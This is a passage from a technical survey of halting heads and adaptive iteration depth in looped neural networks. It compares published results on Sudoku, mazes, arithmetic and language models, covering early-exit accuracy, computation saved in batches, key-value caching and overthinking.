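The HRM paper presents halting as useful at test time too. On Sudoku, its plots show a network with learned halting almost matching the accuracy of one that always runs to the cap, with far fewer iterations on average. They also show accuracy rising when a network trained with a cap of 8 runs with a cap of 16. On ARC-AGI, a higher cap added very little. Under the released evaluation code, a higher cap makes every puzzle run longer, so gains from raising it are evidence that more iterations help, not that the head does.

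ARC Prize found that the iterations matter mostly during training. Raising the maximum number of training iterations from one to two improved HRM's score on ARC-AGI by 13 points, and raising it from one to eight doubled the score. A network trained with up to 16 iterations but run for only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one iteration. Running it for more iterations at test time added much less. This suggests that stopping early need not reduce accuracy much on ARC-AGI, but ARC Prize did not test the head as an exit rule and listed its effect at test time as an open question.

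Ge and colleagues used the head to stop HRM during evaluation on Sudoku. They halted when the halting value, or its lead over the continuing value, passed a threshold, and they varied both thresholds. They concluded that halting does not improve performance and that running the maximum number of iterations gives the best results. This is weak evidence against the head, because if right answers stay right, even a perfect head can only match the accuracy of a full run. Its benefit is the computation it saves. Ge and colleagues also show HRM solving some difficult puzzles in a handful of iterations, so halting early could save computation on those puzzles.

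A later comparison by Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, makes it possible to measure the effect of halting. They trained each network three times and evaluated it both at its published setting, which for HRM and TRM runs every iteration, and with the head deciding when to stop. The mazes are 30 by 30 cells and have only one path from start to goal.

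| Network | Puzzle | Solved, all iterations | Solved, head decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Sudoku-Extreme | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| TRM | Sudoku-Extreme | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| HRM | Mazes | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| TRM | Mazes | 92.2% | 96.4% |

Halting made no real difference to HRM's accuracy. It lowered TRM's accuracy by about two points on Sudoku and raised it by about four on mazes. The maze gain probably comes from a single training run. The three full-length scores average 92.2 with a standard deviation of 13.4, which is possible only if one run scored about 77 per cent and the others nearly 100. In that run, halting seems to have stopped the network at correct answers that later steps would have made wrong. Ge and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits TRM on Sudoku but does not hold for every network and puzzle.

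### How often a network halts on a wrong answer

Hoover and colleagues also measured how often each network halted before its cap and what percentage of the answers were wrong when it did. They tested HRM, TRM and two other looped networks with halting heads, Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) and Tiny Recursive Message Passing (TRMP), as well as two methods that stop without a head.

| Stopping rule | Sudoku: halted | Sudoku: wrong | Mazes: halted | Mazes: wrong |
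|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, head | 54.5% | 0.62% | 21.4% | 0.16% |
| TRM, head | 85.8% | 2.37% | 99.9% | 3.54% |
| EqR, head | 87.5% | 1.61% | 66.0% | 1.06% |
| TRMP, head | 93.8% | 0.05% | 91.2% | 0.73% |
| Energy-Based Reasoners, small gradient | 99.35% | 0.21% | no rule | no rule |
| CRAM, energy test | 99.996% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

All four heads are right on more than 96 per cent of the puzzles where they halt. Training on so few puzzles could have made them overconfident, because a network that has nearly memorised its training puzzles produces few wrong answers for the head to learn from.

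TRM's wrong halts on Sudoku seem to be mostly premature. They occur on 2.0 per cent of test puzzles, almost exactly the accuracy TRM loses when the head controls halting. The simplest explanation is that most of these answers would have become right if the network had continued. If so, a higher threshold should recover some of them.

A network with a low share of wrong halts can also fail to stop on right answers. HRM halted on only 21.4 per cent of the mazes but solved 40.3 per cent, so it ran to the cap with a right answer on nearly half of the mazes it solved. TRMP did the same on about 9 per cent of all mazes. The four networks hardly ever did this on Sudoku.

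The two methods without a head learn an energy, a score meant to be low for good answers. Energy-Based Reasoners stop when the gradient of the energy becomes small. This rule failed on mazes, where the gradient stayed large even at correct solutions. CRAM, Hoover and colleagues' own method, learns an energy for each pair of values in two cells and searches for a board with a low total. On Sudoku, it stops when the total is as low as on the training solutions. On mazes, an empty board has a lower total than the solution, so the search starts with every open cell filled in and stops when no single change lowers the total.

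CRAM's perfect record depends on the type of puzzle. The rules of Sudoku concern pairs of cells, since no two cells in a row, column or box may hold the same digit. A low energy therefore means that the board obeys the rules. Hoover and colleagues found that an energy with one hand-set weight solves every Sudoku in the test, and they warn against treating such puzzles as evidence about harder reasoning. The same caution applies to the heads, because anyone can check a completed Sudoku without knowing how to solve it, and a head on this task may have learned to check the grid. Answers to questions in words usually can't be checked this way.

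### Speed as a sign of confidence

Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, followed a TRM's head on Sudoku-Extreme through training:

| Training steps | Puzzles solved | Average halting iteration | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.2% | 15.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,500 | 19.3% | 13.9 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 30.8% | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| 4,500 | 73.5% | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| 6,500 | 84.7% | 4.4 | 1.00 |

The last column is the correlation between the head's prediction and whether the network had converged. Dillon concludes that the network learns what to answer before it learns when to stop. Much of this order follows from the label, which is whether the answer is correct. Early in training nearly every answer is wrong, so an accurate head almost never halts, and the average number of iterations falls as the network solves more puzzles. If unsolved puzzles run all 16 iterations, the solved ones in the last row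 stop after about 2.3 on average.

By the same estimate, the 15 per cent of puzzles that the network fails to solve take up more than half of its iterations. A head trained on correctness stops the network only when it predicts success, so it cannot cut short a run that it predicts will fail. This also limits the savings in Hoover and colleagues' test, where HRM runs to the cap of 16 iterations on 45.5 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles and so must average at least 7.8.

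Dillon used halting speed to choose between answers. Three networks each ran on four rotated versions of every puzzle in parallel, and the first of the twelve runs to halt supplied the answer. This solved 97.2 per cent of the puzzles, while averaging the predictions of all twelve runs solved 91.5 per cent. Taking the first answer used a total of 18.5 iterations per puzzle across the twelve runs, and averaging used 192.

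In 86.3 per cent of puzzles, at least one of the twelve runs halted after its first iteration, and the chosen answer was right for 99.2 per cent of these. Accuracy was about 85 per cent on the remaining puzzles, and 78 per cent on those among them that needed eight or more further iterations. These figures are for the fastest of twelve runs, so they don't give the accuracy of a single network that halts at the same point. For a single network, Dillon reports that the head's output stayed below 0.5 on the puzzles the network got wrong, and that the network halted before iteration eight on fewer than 5 per cent of them.

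Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, found a similarly sharp separation on a wider set of pencil puzzles. By the end of a run, $q$ averaged about +6 for right answers and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of 99.75 and 0.25 per cent. They then added random noise to the state, ran each puzzle 100 times and kept the answer with the highest $q$. This raised accuracy on their validation puzzles from 80.0 to 94.6 per cent. Taking the most common answer instead gave 86.2 per cent, and picking a right answer whenever any of the 100 runs produced one would have given 96.0. Choosing by $q$ therefore solved nearly every puzzle that had a right answer among its runs, even when right answers were rare.

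These results show that the heads rank answers well, but not that they are calibrated, which is a stronger property. If a head were calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gave a probability of 0.8 would be right, and a score of +6 would mean one error in 400. Hoover and colleagues found about one error in 42 among TRM's halts on Sudoku. The comparison is loose, because the puzzles differ and TRM halts as soon as $q$ passes 0, when its score may be far below +6. But it is a reason not to use a final score to judge how reliable an early stop is.

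### Correct now, or worth continuing

A head can learn to give up if its label records whether further iterations would help. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, trained such a head for language models. They took pretrained Qwen3 models, repeated a block of three middle layers, and gave the block access to its own states from the previous three iterations. With all of this frozen, they fitted a single linear layer that reads the average state over the question and outputs the probability of continuing. Its label is

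$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_{t < u \le 16} \ell_u < \ell_t - 0.01 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on the correct answer after iteration $t$. The label is 1 if any later iteration up to the sixteenth lowers the loss by more than 0.01. Ouro's second stage also trains a gate on measured improvement, but its label looks back at what the latest iteration gained, whereas this one looks ahead. Because the network no longer changes, the training program can compute all 16 losses once, in advance. Fitting the head took 200 training steps on about 5,000 examples.

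For comparison, Wang, Feng and colleagues fitted a head of the same size on the same frozen network to predict whether the current answer was wrong. They tested both on 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Exit rule | Correct | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Always 2 | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Always 8 | 53.6% | 8.00 |
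| Head trained on correctness | 55.7% | 2.12 |
| Head trained on improvement | 56.9% | 2.04 |

They explain the last two rows by saying that a correctness label cannot distinguish a question that more computation would solve from one that is too hard for the model. On this test, the model got 1,087 questions wrong after two iterations, and it answered only 151 of those correctly at any other number of iterations up to 16. A head that followed the correctness labels exactly would run the other 936 to the cap, which alone would raise the average above six iterations.

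However, the correctness head's average depth was only 2.12, so it did not behave that way. Wang, Feng and colleagues use separate data to choose each threshold, taking the one with the lowest average depth that does not worsen the loss. This probably kept the head from continuing on most of the hopeless questions. The improvement label did better by 1.2 points, but the labels' different treatment of hopeless questions may not fully explain the difference.

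Most of the gain over a single iteration comes from a minimum of two that Wang, Feng and colleagues imposed, because the improvement head usually stopped after one without it. With the minimum in place, the head stopped at exactly two iterations on 97.3 per cent of questions and went further on only about 65 of the 2,400. Of those answers, 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The head is therefore usually right when it continues past two, but it finds only about a third of the 151 questions that a different number of iterations would have solved.

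Predicting improvement in a language model is also much harder than recognising a solved Sudoku. The head's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of label, was 68 per cent after one iteration and 59 per cent after eight, where guessing would give 50. On five other tests, including school mathematics and science questions, adaptive stopping beat the best fixed number of iterations by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Each of those tests had its own head and threshold, so the results don't show that one head can work for all of them.

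## Why a jointly trained halting head may save little computation

In joint training, the stopping distribution determines both when the network exits and how much each iteration's loss counts. A network that saves little computation may therefore have a poor halting head, poor early states, or both. Two 2026 studies try to separate these causes. Popescu and colleagues compare several ways of training the network and then apply different exit rules to each resulting trajectory. Wu and colleagues count the iterations that language models with trained heads actually run, for single tokens and for whole batches.

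### Learned heads against fixed loss weights

Popescu and colleagues trained small looped transformers on MANO, a set of arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations on whole numbers modulo 23. The expressions use prefix notation, so + 7 × 4 5 means 7 + 4 × 5. The answer is 4, the remainder after dividing 27 by 23. The looped block has four layers and runs for at most six iterations. The input does not include the length of the expression, so the network has to infer the difficulty from the expression itself.

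Some of the networks had a halting head and trained on PonderNet's loss. Others had no head and trained with fixed loss weights, which were either equal or geometric, with 30 per cent on the first iteration, 30 per cent of the remainder on the second, and so on. After training, the networks without a head stopped once the best answer's score led the next best by a set margin. The table gives the lowest average number of iterations that reached each level of accuracy, over three training runs:

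| Training | Exit rule | 95% correct | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Fixed geometric weights | Same iteration for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Linear head, geometric prior | Head | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer head, geometric prior | Head | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
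| Fixed equal weights | Same iteration for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Linear head, uniform prior | Head | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer head, uniform prior | Head | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

The networks with fixed weights needed about half as many iterations as those with a head, even though Popescu and colleagues chose the best penalty weight $\beta$ for each kind of head. The two groups differ in both training and exit rule, but the second row helps to separate the effects. With geometric weights and no adaptive rule, a network reached 95 per cent accuracy in 2.5 iterations, roughly as many as the linear head needed, and it went on to reach higher accuracies than any network with a head and a geometric prior. The margin rule then saved another iteration or two.

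The heads learned to respond to difficulty, putting more stopping probability on later iterations for longer expressions. But forced exits show that many of their networks gave less accurate answers at the early iterations, especially on long expressions. In one network with a head, a geometric prior and $\beta = 0.1$, even the answer at the sixth iteration was right only 76.1 per cent of the time. A network with fixed geometric weights was right 100 per cent of the time at that iteration, and no exit rule could have made up the difference.

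The damage depends on the task. On the parity of strings of 1 to 40 bits, every kind of training reached about 99 per cent accuracy. With a uniform prior, the linear head averaged 1.77 iterations, while a confidence rule on a network with equal fixed weights averaged 1.30, both at 99.6 per cent accuracy.

### New heads on frozen networks

A weak head could still explain part of the result on MANO. To test this, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new heads, which could select exits but not change the states. On the network with fixed geometric weights, the new heads came close to the accuracy of the last iteration at a much lower average depth. On the networks trained jointly with a head, new heads with either one or two layers did about as well as the originals.

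Popescu and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the trajectory that joint training produces, and much less to the head's ability to read it. The frozen tests support this well for MANO, since the same kind of head succeeded on one set of states and failed on the other. Popescu and colleagues also compared two training signals for the new heads. PonderNet's expected loss gave better results than labels based on the gain from one more iteration, which were modelled on Ouro's second stage. Those labels made the heads stop later without improving accuracy.

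As $\beta$ grows, a learned head's stopping distribution approaches the prior, so its loss approaches the one with fixed weights. Popescu and colleagues tried no $\beta$ above 0.1 with geometric priors, so they did not test whether a much stronger penalty would have repaired the states.

### Predicting four iterations and running eight

Wu and colleagues trained looped language models from scratch, with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a cap of eight iterations. They measure quality in bits per byte, the total prediction loss on a text in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes:

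$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$th token and $B$ is the number of bytes. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one to which it gave a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits. Dividing by bytes makes the figure comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Lower values are better. Running the same weights on another type of GPU changed the result by up to 0.0045, so smaller differences between separate evaluations mean little.

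Their baseline is a model of the same size without a head, from sampled-depth training with a mean of eight iterations. The table compares the iterations that the heads predict with those that tokens run:

| Training loss | Parameters | Expected halting steps | Realised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 140M | 3.81 | 7.86 |
| Mixture | 370M | 3.74 | 7.76 |
| Mixture | 770M | 3.63 | 7.67 |
| Mixture | 1.3B | 3.61 | 7.61 |
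| Per-step, $\beta = 0.1$ | 140M | 4.33 | 3.11 |
| Per-step, $\beta = 0.1$ | 370M | 4.07 | 2.83 |
| Per-step, $\beta = 0.1$ | 770M | 4.00 | 2.75 |

Models with the mixture loss stop when the accumulated halting probability reaches 90 per cent, and models with the per-step loss stop at 30 per cent. Each threshold selects a percentile of the halting distribution, so the actual number of steps can be far above or below the predicted number. A head that matched the prior exactly would pass 90 per cent at iteration six, so the prior does not explain the late stops.

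Lowering the threshold makes the mixture-loss models stop sooner, but quality falls quickly. At 7.8 iterations, the 370-million-parameter model is 0.006 bits per byte better than the baseline. At 5.5 iterations it is 0.047 worse than the baseline run for the same number of iterations, and at 3.0 it is 0.168 worse. Drawing the stopping point at random from the stopping distribution achieves the predicted average, but at 3.8 iterations the model is 0.198 worse. At every size, these models can save at most about one of eight iterations before they become worse than the baseline.

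The cause is the mixture loss, which makes it hard to predict from any single state. Predicting from the last state alone raises prediction loss by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. This increase also varies widely between training runs, as expected for a state that the mixture loss never scored by itself. The problem is unlikely to come from the shortened blend of states that these models use when they exit early. When Wu and colleagues used the same kind of blend to predict from the per-step models, the result changed by no more than 0.0011.

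Adaptive Computation Time, which also trains on a blend, had a related problem. Wu and colleagues tried seven values of its penalty at 140 million parameters. Tokens ran nearly all eight iterations with the two lowest values, and every token stopped after one iteration with the three highest, at any of the usual thresholds. Depth varied much among tokens only with the two middle values, and both of those models lost their lead over the baseline at about 6.5 iterations. These results support Deng and colleagues' complaint that small changes in the penalty push the network to one extreme or the other.

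### The per-step loss needs a strong prior

The per-step models with 140 million parameters needed a strong prior to make usable early predictions. The same holds at 370 million, where Wu and colleagues crossed both losses with three strengths of the prior and stopped every token after three iterations or after eight:

| Training | Three iterations | Eight iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no head | 1.108 | 1.088 |
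| Mixture loss, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1.277 | 1.081 |
| Mixture loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.276 | 1.081 |
| Mixture loss, $\beta = 1.0$ | 1.275 | 1.081 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1.251 | 1.092 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.094 | 1.087 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 1.0$ | 1.096 | 1.094 |

At three iterations, a stronger prior improves the per-step loss by 0.157 bits per byte but does not change the mixture loss. With the weak prior, the per-step model also rarely stops early. Even when tokens can stop at an accumulated halting probability of 5 per cent, they run for more than six iterations on average.

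This agrees with Popescu and colleagues about the cause, but shows that joint training can produce good early states. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ worked here, but at the same value their network answered only 76 per cent of MANO expressions correctly. One likely reason is that the effect of $\beta$ depends on how much the loss differs between iterations. At 140 million parameters, going from one iteration to eight lowers the language model's loss by about 0.2 nats per token on average, or twice this $\beta$. On MANO, guessing among 23 answers gives a loss of about 3.1 nats and solving the expression gives almost none, a difference of about 31 times $\beta$. The same penalty can therefore restrain the head in a language model but barely affect it on a task with one right answer.

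### Whether the right tokens get more iterations

With the per-step loss and $\beta = 0.1$, models run about three iterations and beat the baseline at the same depth by 0.020 to 0.025 bits per byte. The head may have given more iterations to the tokens that needed them, or the training may have produced better states at three iterations. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues shuffled the exit iterations that the rule had chosen among the tokens, which kept the total computation the same. At 140 million parameters, the loss rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285. The head's choice of tokens therefore lowered the loss by 0.008, about two-fifths of the lead.

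Shuffling depths among tokens slightly overstates the value of the head's choice of depths. A random mix of short and long runs is worse than giving every token the average depth, because the short runs lose more than the long ones gain. Compared with that uniform depth, the head's choice was worth 0.005.

Most of the rest of the head's lead came from the baseline's weakness at low depths, since only about 4 per cent of the baseline's training sequences ran for three iterations or fewer. When Wu and colleagues retrained the baseline with a mean of four iterations, the head's lead at three iterations fell from 0.0205 to 0.0064, and most of what remained came from the choice of tokens. They ran this check only at the smallest model size. At 370 and 770 million parameters, a model trained to run exactly three iterations on every token performed as well as the model with a head held to the same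 depth, although serving several depths this way would require a separate set of weights for each.

The head's allocation of iterations across tokens could also be better. Wu and colleagues sorted tokens into fifths by their loss after all eight iterations. At 140 million parameters, the hardest fifth received the most iterations, 3.5 on average, but the extra iterations lowered its loss by only 0.12 nats, compared with 0.34 for the middle fifth, which benefited most. The head allocates iterations more by difficulty than by the benefit of continuing, and some go to tokens that no amount of computation would make predictable.

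### A batch waits for its slowest token

A server usually generates text for many users at once. Each pass through the network produces one token for every sequence in the batch and ends only when the last of these tokens has stopped, so the time it takes depends on the largest number of iterations in the batch, not the average. If one token in ten needed six or more iterations, independently of the others, a batch of 32 tokens would finish in fewer than six iterations only about 3 per cent of the time, since $0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$.

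Wu and colleagues generated text in batches of 32 with the per-step models and recorded the depth of every pass. The last two columns give the model's lead over the baseline in bits per byte, with the baseline running either as many iterations as the average token or as many as the batch:

| Parameters | Average token | Batch of 32 | Lead at the token's depth | Lead at the batch's depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
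| 140M | 3.13 | 4.71 | 0.0182 | 0.0004 |
| 370M | 2.84 | 4.40 | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |
| 770M | 2.76 | 4.37 | 0.0224 | 0.0030 |

Only the lead at 770 million parameters clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues estimate that this lead amounts to about 9 per cent more text per second at equal quality.

Running times show the same loss. At 370 million parameters, a batch of 32 ran 1.62 times as fast as with all eight iterations, whereas the same network fixed at its average depth would have run 2.25 times as fast. For one sequence at a time, the figures were close, at 2.08 and 2.17. The speed-up was only 1.18 times when reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens, because the network processes all the prompt's tokens together. The layers before and after the loop always run, so even stopping every token after one iteration would make these models only about three times as fast.

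One remedy is to remove stopped tokens from the batch before each iteration. When Wu and colleagues tried this, generation became about 15 per cent slower, because an iteration over a few tokens takes nearly as long as one over 32 and the regrouping adds work. Another remedy is to give a stopped token's place to a token from another sequence, since every iteration uses the same weights. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but they report that Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis have since done so for Ouro and for the model by Geiping and colleagues. Refilling the places removes the wait, and the saving then depends on the average number of steps that tokens actually run.

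### What a stopped token leaves behind

Generating one sequence at a time avoids the wait but can leave later tokens without information they need from earlier ones. In a transformer, each token stores two vectors at every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. A looped network stores a separate set for every iteration. If a token stops after three iterations, it has no keys and values for the fourth, so they are missing when a later token runs a fourth iteration. This does not happen in a batch, because stopped tokens keep computing until the pass ends.

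Wu and colleagues compared three ways to handle the missing keys and values. When they left the entries empty, the per-step models fell behind the baseline by 0.028 to 0.043 bits per byte. Reusing the keys and values from the iteration at which the token stopped kept almost all of the lead, 0.019 to 0.022, and took no measurable extra time. In the two larger models, computing new entries by feeding the token's last state through the later layers did worse than leaving them empty.

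It is unclear why reuse works. The true keys and values at later iterations differ from the reused ones by 13 to 26 per cent on average, so reuse does not work simply because the token has stopped changing. Reuse also recovered nearly all of the loss in some models with much larger differences, but in Ouro, where the differences were also larger, it did no better than protecting the first token alone.

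### Outside tests of Ouro's gate

Ouro's gate has had more independent testing than any other halting head. Popescu and colleagues tested the two base models on six sets of multiple-choice questions each. For every combination they compared the gate with the best of several rules that need no training and stop when the prediction looks confident or has settled. These are half of the results, with average iterations in brackets:

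| Model and questions | Gate | Best untrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 67.6% (3.75) | 67.3% (3.86) |
| 1.4B, ARC-Easy | 82.9% (2.72) | 83.2% (2.69) |
| 1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8% (3.94) | 72.9% (3.13) |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 74.4% (3.33) | 74.7% (3.30) |
| 2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4% (3.78) | 41.6% (2.63) |
| 2.6B, CommonsenseQA | 81.1% (2.49) | 80.5% (2.37) |

Across all twelve combinations, the gate averages 69.2 per cent accuracy with 3.27 iterations, and the untrained rules average 68.9 per cent with 3.21. The untrained rule is more accurate with fewer iterations in three combinations, and the gate is at least as accurate with fewer iterations in another three. Popescu and colleagues see the same pattern here as on MANO, but this evidence is weaker. It shows that Ouro's gate is no better than simple rules, but not that joint training harmed Ouro's states, because there is no Ouro trained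 with fixed weights for comparison.

Wu and colleagues found that the gate of the 2.6-billion-parameter model is good at selecting which tokens to stop early. With a threshold of only 5 per cent, tokens ran 2.44 of the four iterations on average. Assigning the same average depth without regard to the token would have made the loss 0.30 bits per byte higher than with the gate. For tokens that the gate stopped at the second iteration, that iteration had lowered the loss from 4.02 to 2.35 nats, and the next two would have lowered it only to 2.30.

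But stopping this early still increased the loss by 0.018 bits per byte compared with a full run. At a threshold of 50 per cent, which left quality unchanged, tokens ran an average of 3.55 iterations, and batches of 32 tokens ran an average of 3.96. This saved about a tenth of the iterations per token, but only about 1 per cent per batch.

The size of the saving, and which method saves more, also depend on how an evaluator sets the threshold. Pagadala chose thresholds for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on one set of questions and tested them on 4,750 others. When the only condition was an estimated accuracy loss of at most one percentage point, the gate saved 36 per cent of the iterations, slightly more than a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answer would change again. However, the gate lost more than a point on the test questions in two of the three benchmarks. With a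 stricter condition that allowed for sampling error, the gate saved 19 per cent and the classifier 24 per cent.

The gate was more dependable on an unfamiliar benchmark, Social IQa, where it saved 3 per cent of the iterations without losing accuracy. The classifier saved 48 per cent but lost 3.3 points of accuracy. These savings are hypothetical, since Ouro's released code computes all four iterations anyway.

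Some evidence suggests that the gate could stop computation much sooner. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined when the most probable next token settles, meaning that it no longer changes with further iterations. In Ouro and two other families of looped models, 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in generated answers had settled by the end of the first iteration. Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the token had settled.

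That delay overstates how late the gate is in normal use. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six iterations instead of the four used in training, and on average the gate fired after an ordinary run would have ended. They also counted the gate as firing only once its score stayed above 0.5, while Ouro's own rule adds up the probabilities and can stop with lower scores. The labels in Ouro's second training stage never set a stopping probability above 0.56, so 0.5 is a high threshold.

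Later iterations may still be useful after the top choice has settled. In most of the models, including Ouro, 73 to 88 per cent of the change in the predicted probabilities came after that point, and such changes affect bits per byte. Generated answers may also be unusually easy to predict, since the model wrote them. On Wikipedia text, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that Ouro's top choice after three iterations matches its final one for 92 per cent of tokens. This is consistent with the small gain from the fourth iteration in Ouro's own benchmark results.

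### Why the two studies differ on time saved

Popescu and colleagues conclude that fewer average iterations mean real savings in time, while Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage disappears in practice. They differ mainly because they count time for different kinds of work. For Ouro, Popescu and colleagues estimate that the gate makes the 1.4-billion-parameter model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four sets of questions and lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Each of these speed-ups equals four divided by the average number of iterations, so the estimates count only each question's own iterations and leave out time spent waiting for others in a batch.

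On MANO, a confidence rule cut the average from 6 iterations to 1.26, but the network ran only 1.36 times as fast because other parts of the computation also take time. One rule based on changes in the state stopped so late that it made the network slower than a full run.

Both studies can therefore be right. A multiple-choice question that runs alone and stops once doesn't wait for slower sequences in a batch, and no later tokens need the keys and values that were skipped. Wu and colleagues also measured nearly the full saving when they generated one sequence at a time. The studies also measure quality differently. A multiple-choice answer can stay correct while its probability changes, so a model can usually stop earlier when quality is measured by accuracy than by bits per byte.

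### A limit on what a head can gain

Wu and colleagues propose a calculation that shows, before anyone trains a head, how much it could achieve. It assumes that stopping early never gives a better prediction than running to the cap. Let $L(n)$ be the baseline's loss after $n$ iterations, $T$ the cap, and $L^*$ the loss of the best model trained to run all $T$. A head whose tokens run $n$ iterations on average can then beat the baseline at that depth by at most

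$$L(n) - L^* = \big[L(n) - L(T)\big] + \big[L(T) - L^*\big].$$

The first bracket is what the baseline loses by stopping at $n$ iterations, and the second is what it loses through its training method. At 370 million parameters and three iterations, these are 0.020 and 0.007 bits per byte, so the lead cannot exceed about 0.03. In a batch of 32, an average of three iterations per token means about 4.65 iterations per pass. The baseline loses only 0.0055 by stopping at 4.65 iterations, so the limit falls to about 0.01.

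The limit on what a halting head can gain is low because these language models improve little from iterations four to eight. Ouro's loss falls more than fifteen times as far over the range its gate uses, so a head has more to gain there. However, a loss curve can also be steep because the model was poorly trained at low depths. When Wu and colleagues trained a baseline with a cap of 32 iterations, it was more than 0.4 bits per byte worse at eight iterations than a model trained to run eight. A head could easily beat that baseline at eight iterations without saving any computation over the model trained to run eight.

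The assumption behind the limit can also fail if later iterations turn right answers into wrong ones, as seems to have happened in one of the Tiny Recursive Model's maze runs. A head that stops before this happens can be more accurate than a full run.

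## What happens when a network runs longer than it was trained to

The repeated block determines whether extra iterations preserve or spoil a correct answer, so the clearest tests leave out the halting head and run every input for a fixed number of iterations. In many of these tests, accuracy rises and then falls, a pattern called overthinking. Other networks have kept their accuracy for as many iterations as anyone has tried.

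### Two updates that pass the same test

Suppose two networks each have a single number as their state. The number starts at 0.5, and the network's answer counts as correct while the number is between 1 and 2. At each iteration, the first network multiplies its number by 1.1, and the second multiplies its number by 0.8 and then adds 0.3.

| Iteration | $1.1h$ | $0.8h + 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
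| 8 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 14 | 1.90 | 1.46 |
| 15 | 2.09 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 8.72 | 1.50 |

The growing network is right from iteration 8 to iteration 14 and wrong at every later iteration. The other network is right from iteration 4 onwards because it settles at 1.5, its fixed point, which is the value that the update leaves unchanged. Each iteration removes a fifth of the remaining distance to that value. Both networks are right at iteration 10, so training with a loss applied only at that iteration does not favor the one that stays right.

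A fixed point doesn't guarantee that a correct answer will stay correct, either. The update $0.8h + 0.5$ converges just as reliably, but to 2.5, which is outside the correct range. It passes through that range from iteration 2 to iteration 6, so a loss at iteration 5 would not penalize it.

Training at several depths removes some of these false solutions. Suppose a number starts at 0.5, grows by a constant factor, and gives the right answer while it is between 1 and 2. Its last right iteration comes about twice as late as its first, whatever the factor, because it must double to reach 1 and quadruple to reach 2. If training requires right answers at every iteration from 5 to 20, no constant factor works. If it requires them only from 8 to 14, a factor of 1.1 still works. Sampled-depth training therefore helps more when it covers a wide range of depths, although no finite range can rule out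 every update that fails later.

### Deep Thinking networks

The first systematic tests used small convolutional networks, a type common in image processing. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped versions on easy problems, then gave them harder problems and more iterations. Later papers call the design a Deep Thinking network. One task was prefix sums, in which the network reads a string of bits and reports, for each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The other tasks were tracing the path through a maze and finding the best move in a chess puzzle.

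Networks trained on 32-bit strings with 9 to 11 iterations solved only 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings with the same number of iterations, but over 90 per cent with more. Ordinary networks with separate weights for each layer never passed 53 per cent, even with 528 layers. On mazes, networks trained on 9 × 9 grids with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 ones, and over 70 per cent with five more iterations. Extra iterations improved performance on chess only modestly.

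These results are evidence that extra iterations can help, but the scoring could hide a later decline because Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident. In one of their examples, a network trained with six iterations solved a maze at the seventh, kept the solution at the eighth, and then changed a few pixels at the ninth.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran such networks for much longer and called the decline overthinking. When networks trained on 32-bit strings ran for too many iterations, their accuracy collapsed on 48-bit strings. It also fell on 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training problems, so the failure does not require a hard input. On chess, accuracy fell sharply after about 70 iterations. Taking the most confident answer reduced the problem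 only slightly.

### Input recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the state gradually lost information about the problem, so they attached the original input to the state at every iteration, a form of input injection they call recall.

They also changed the training so that the network would learn to improve a partial solution from any point. With a cap of $m$ iterations, the training program draws a number $n$ between 0 and $m-1$, and then a number $k$ between 1 and $m-n$. It runs the block $n$ times without recording gradients, runs it $k$ more times, and scores the answer. This progressive loss combines with the ordinary loss after all $m$ iterations:

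$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{m} + \alpha\, L_{\text{progressive}}.$$

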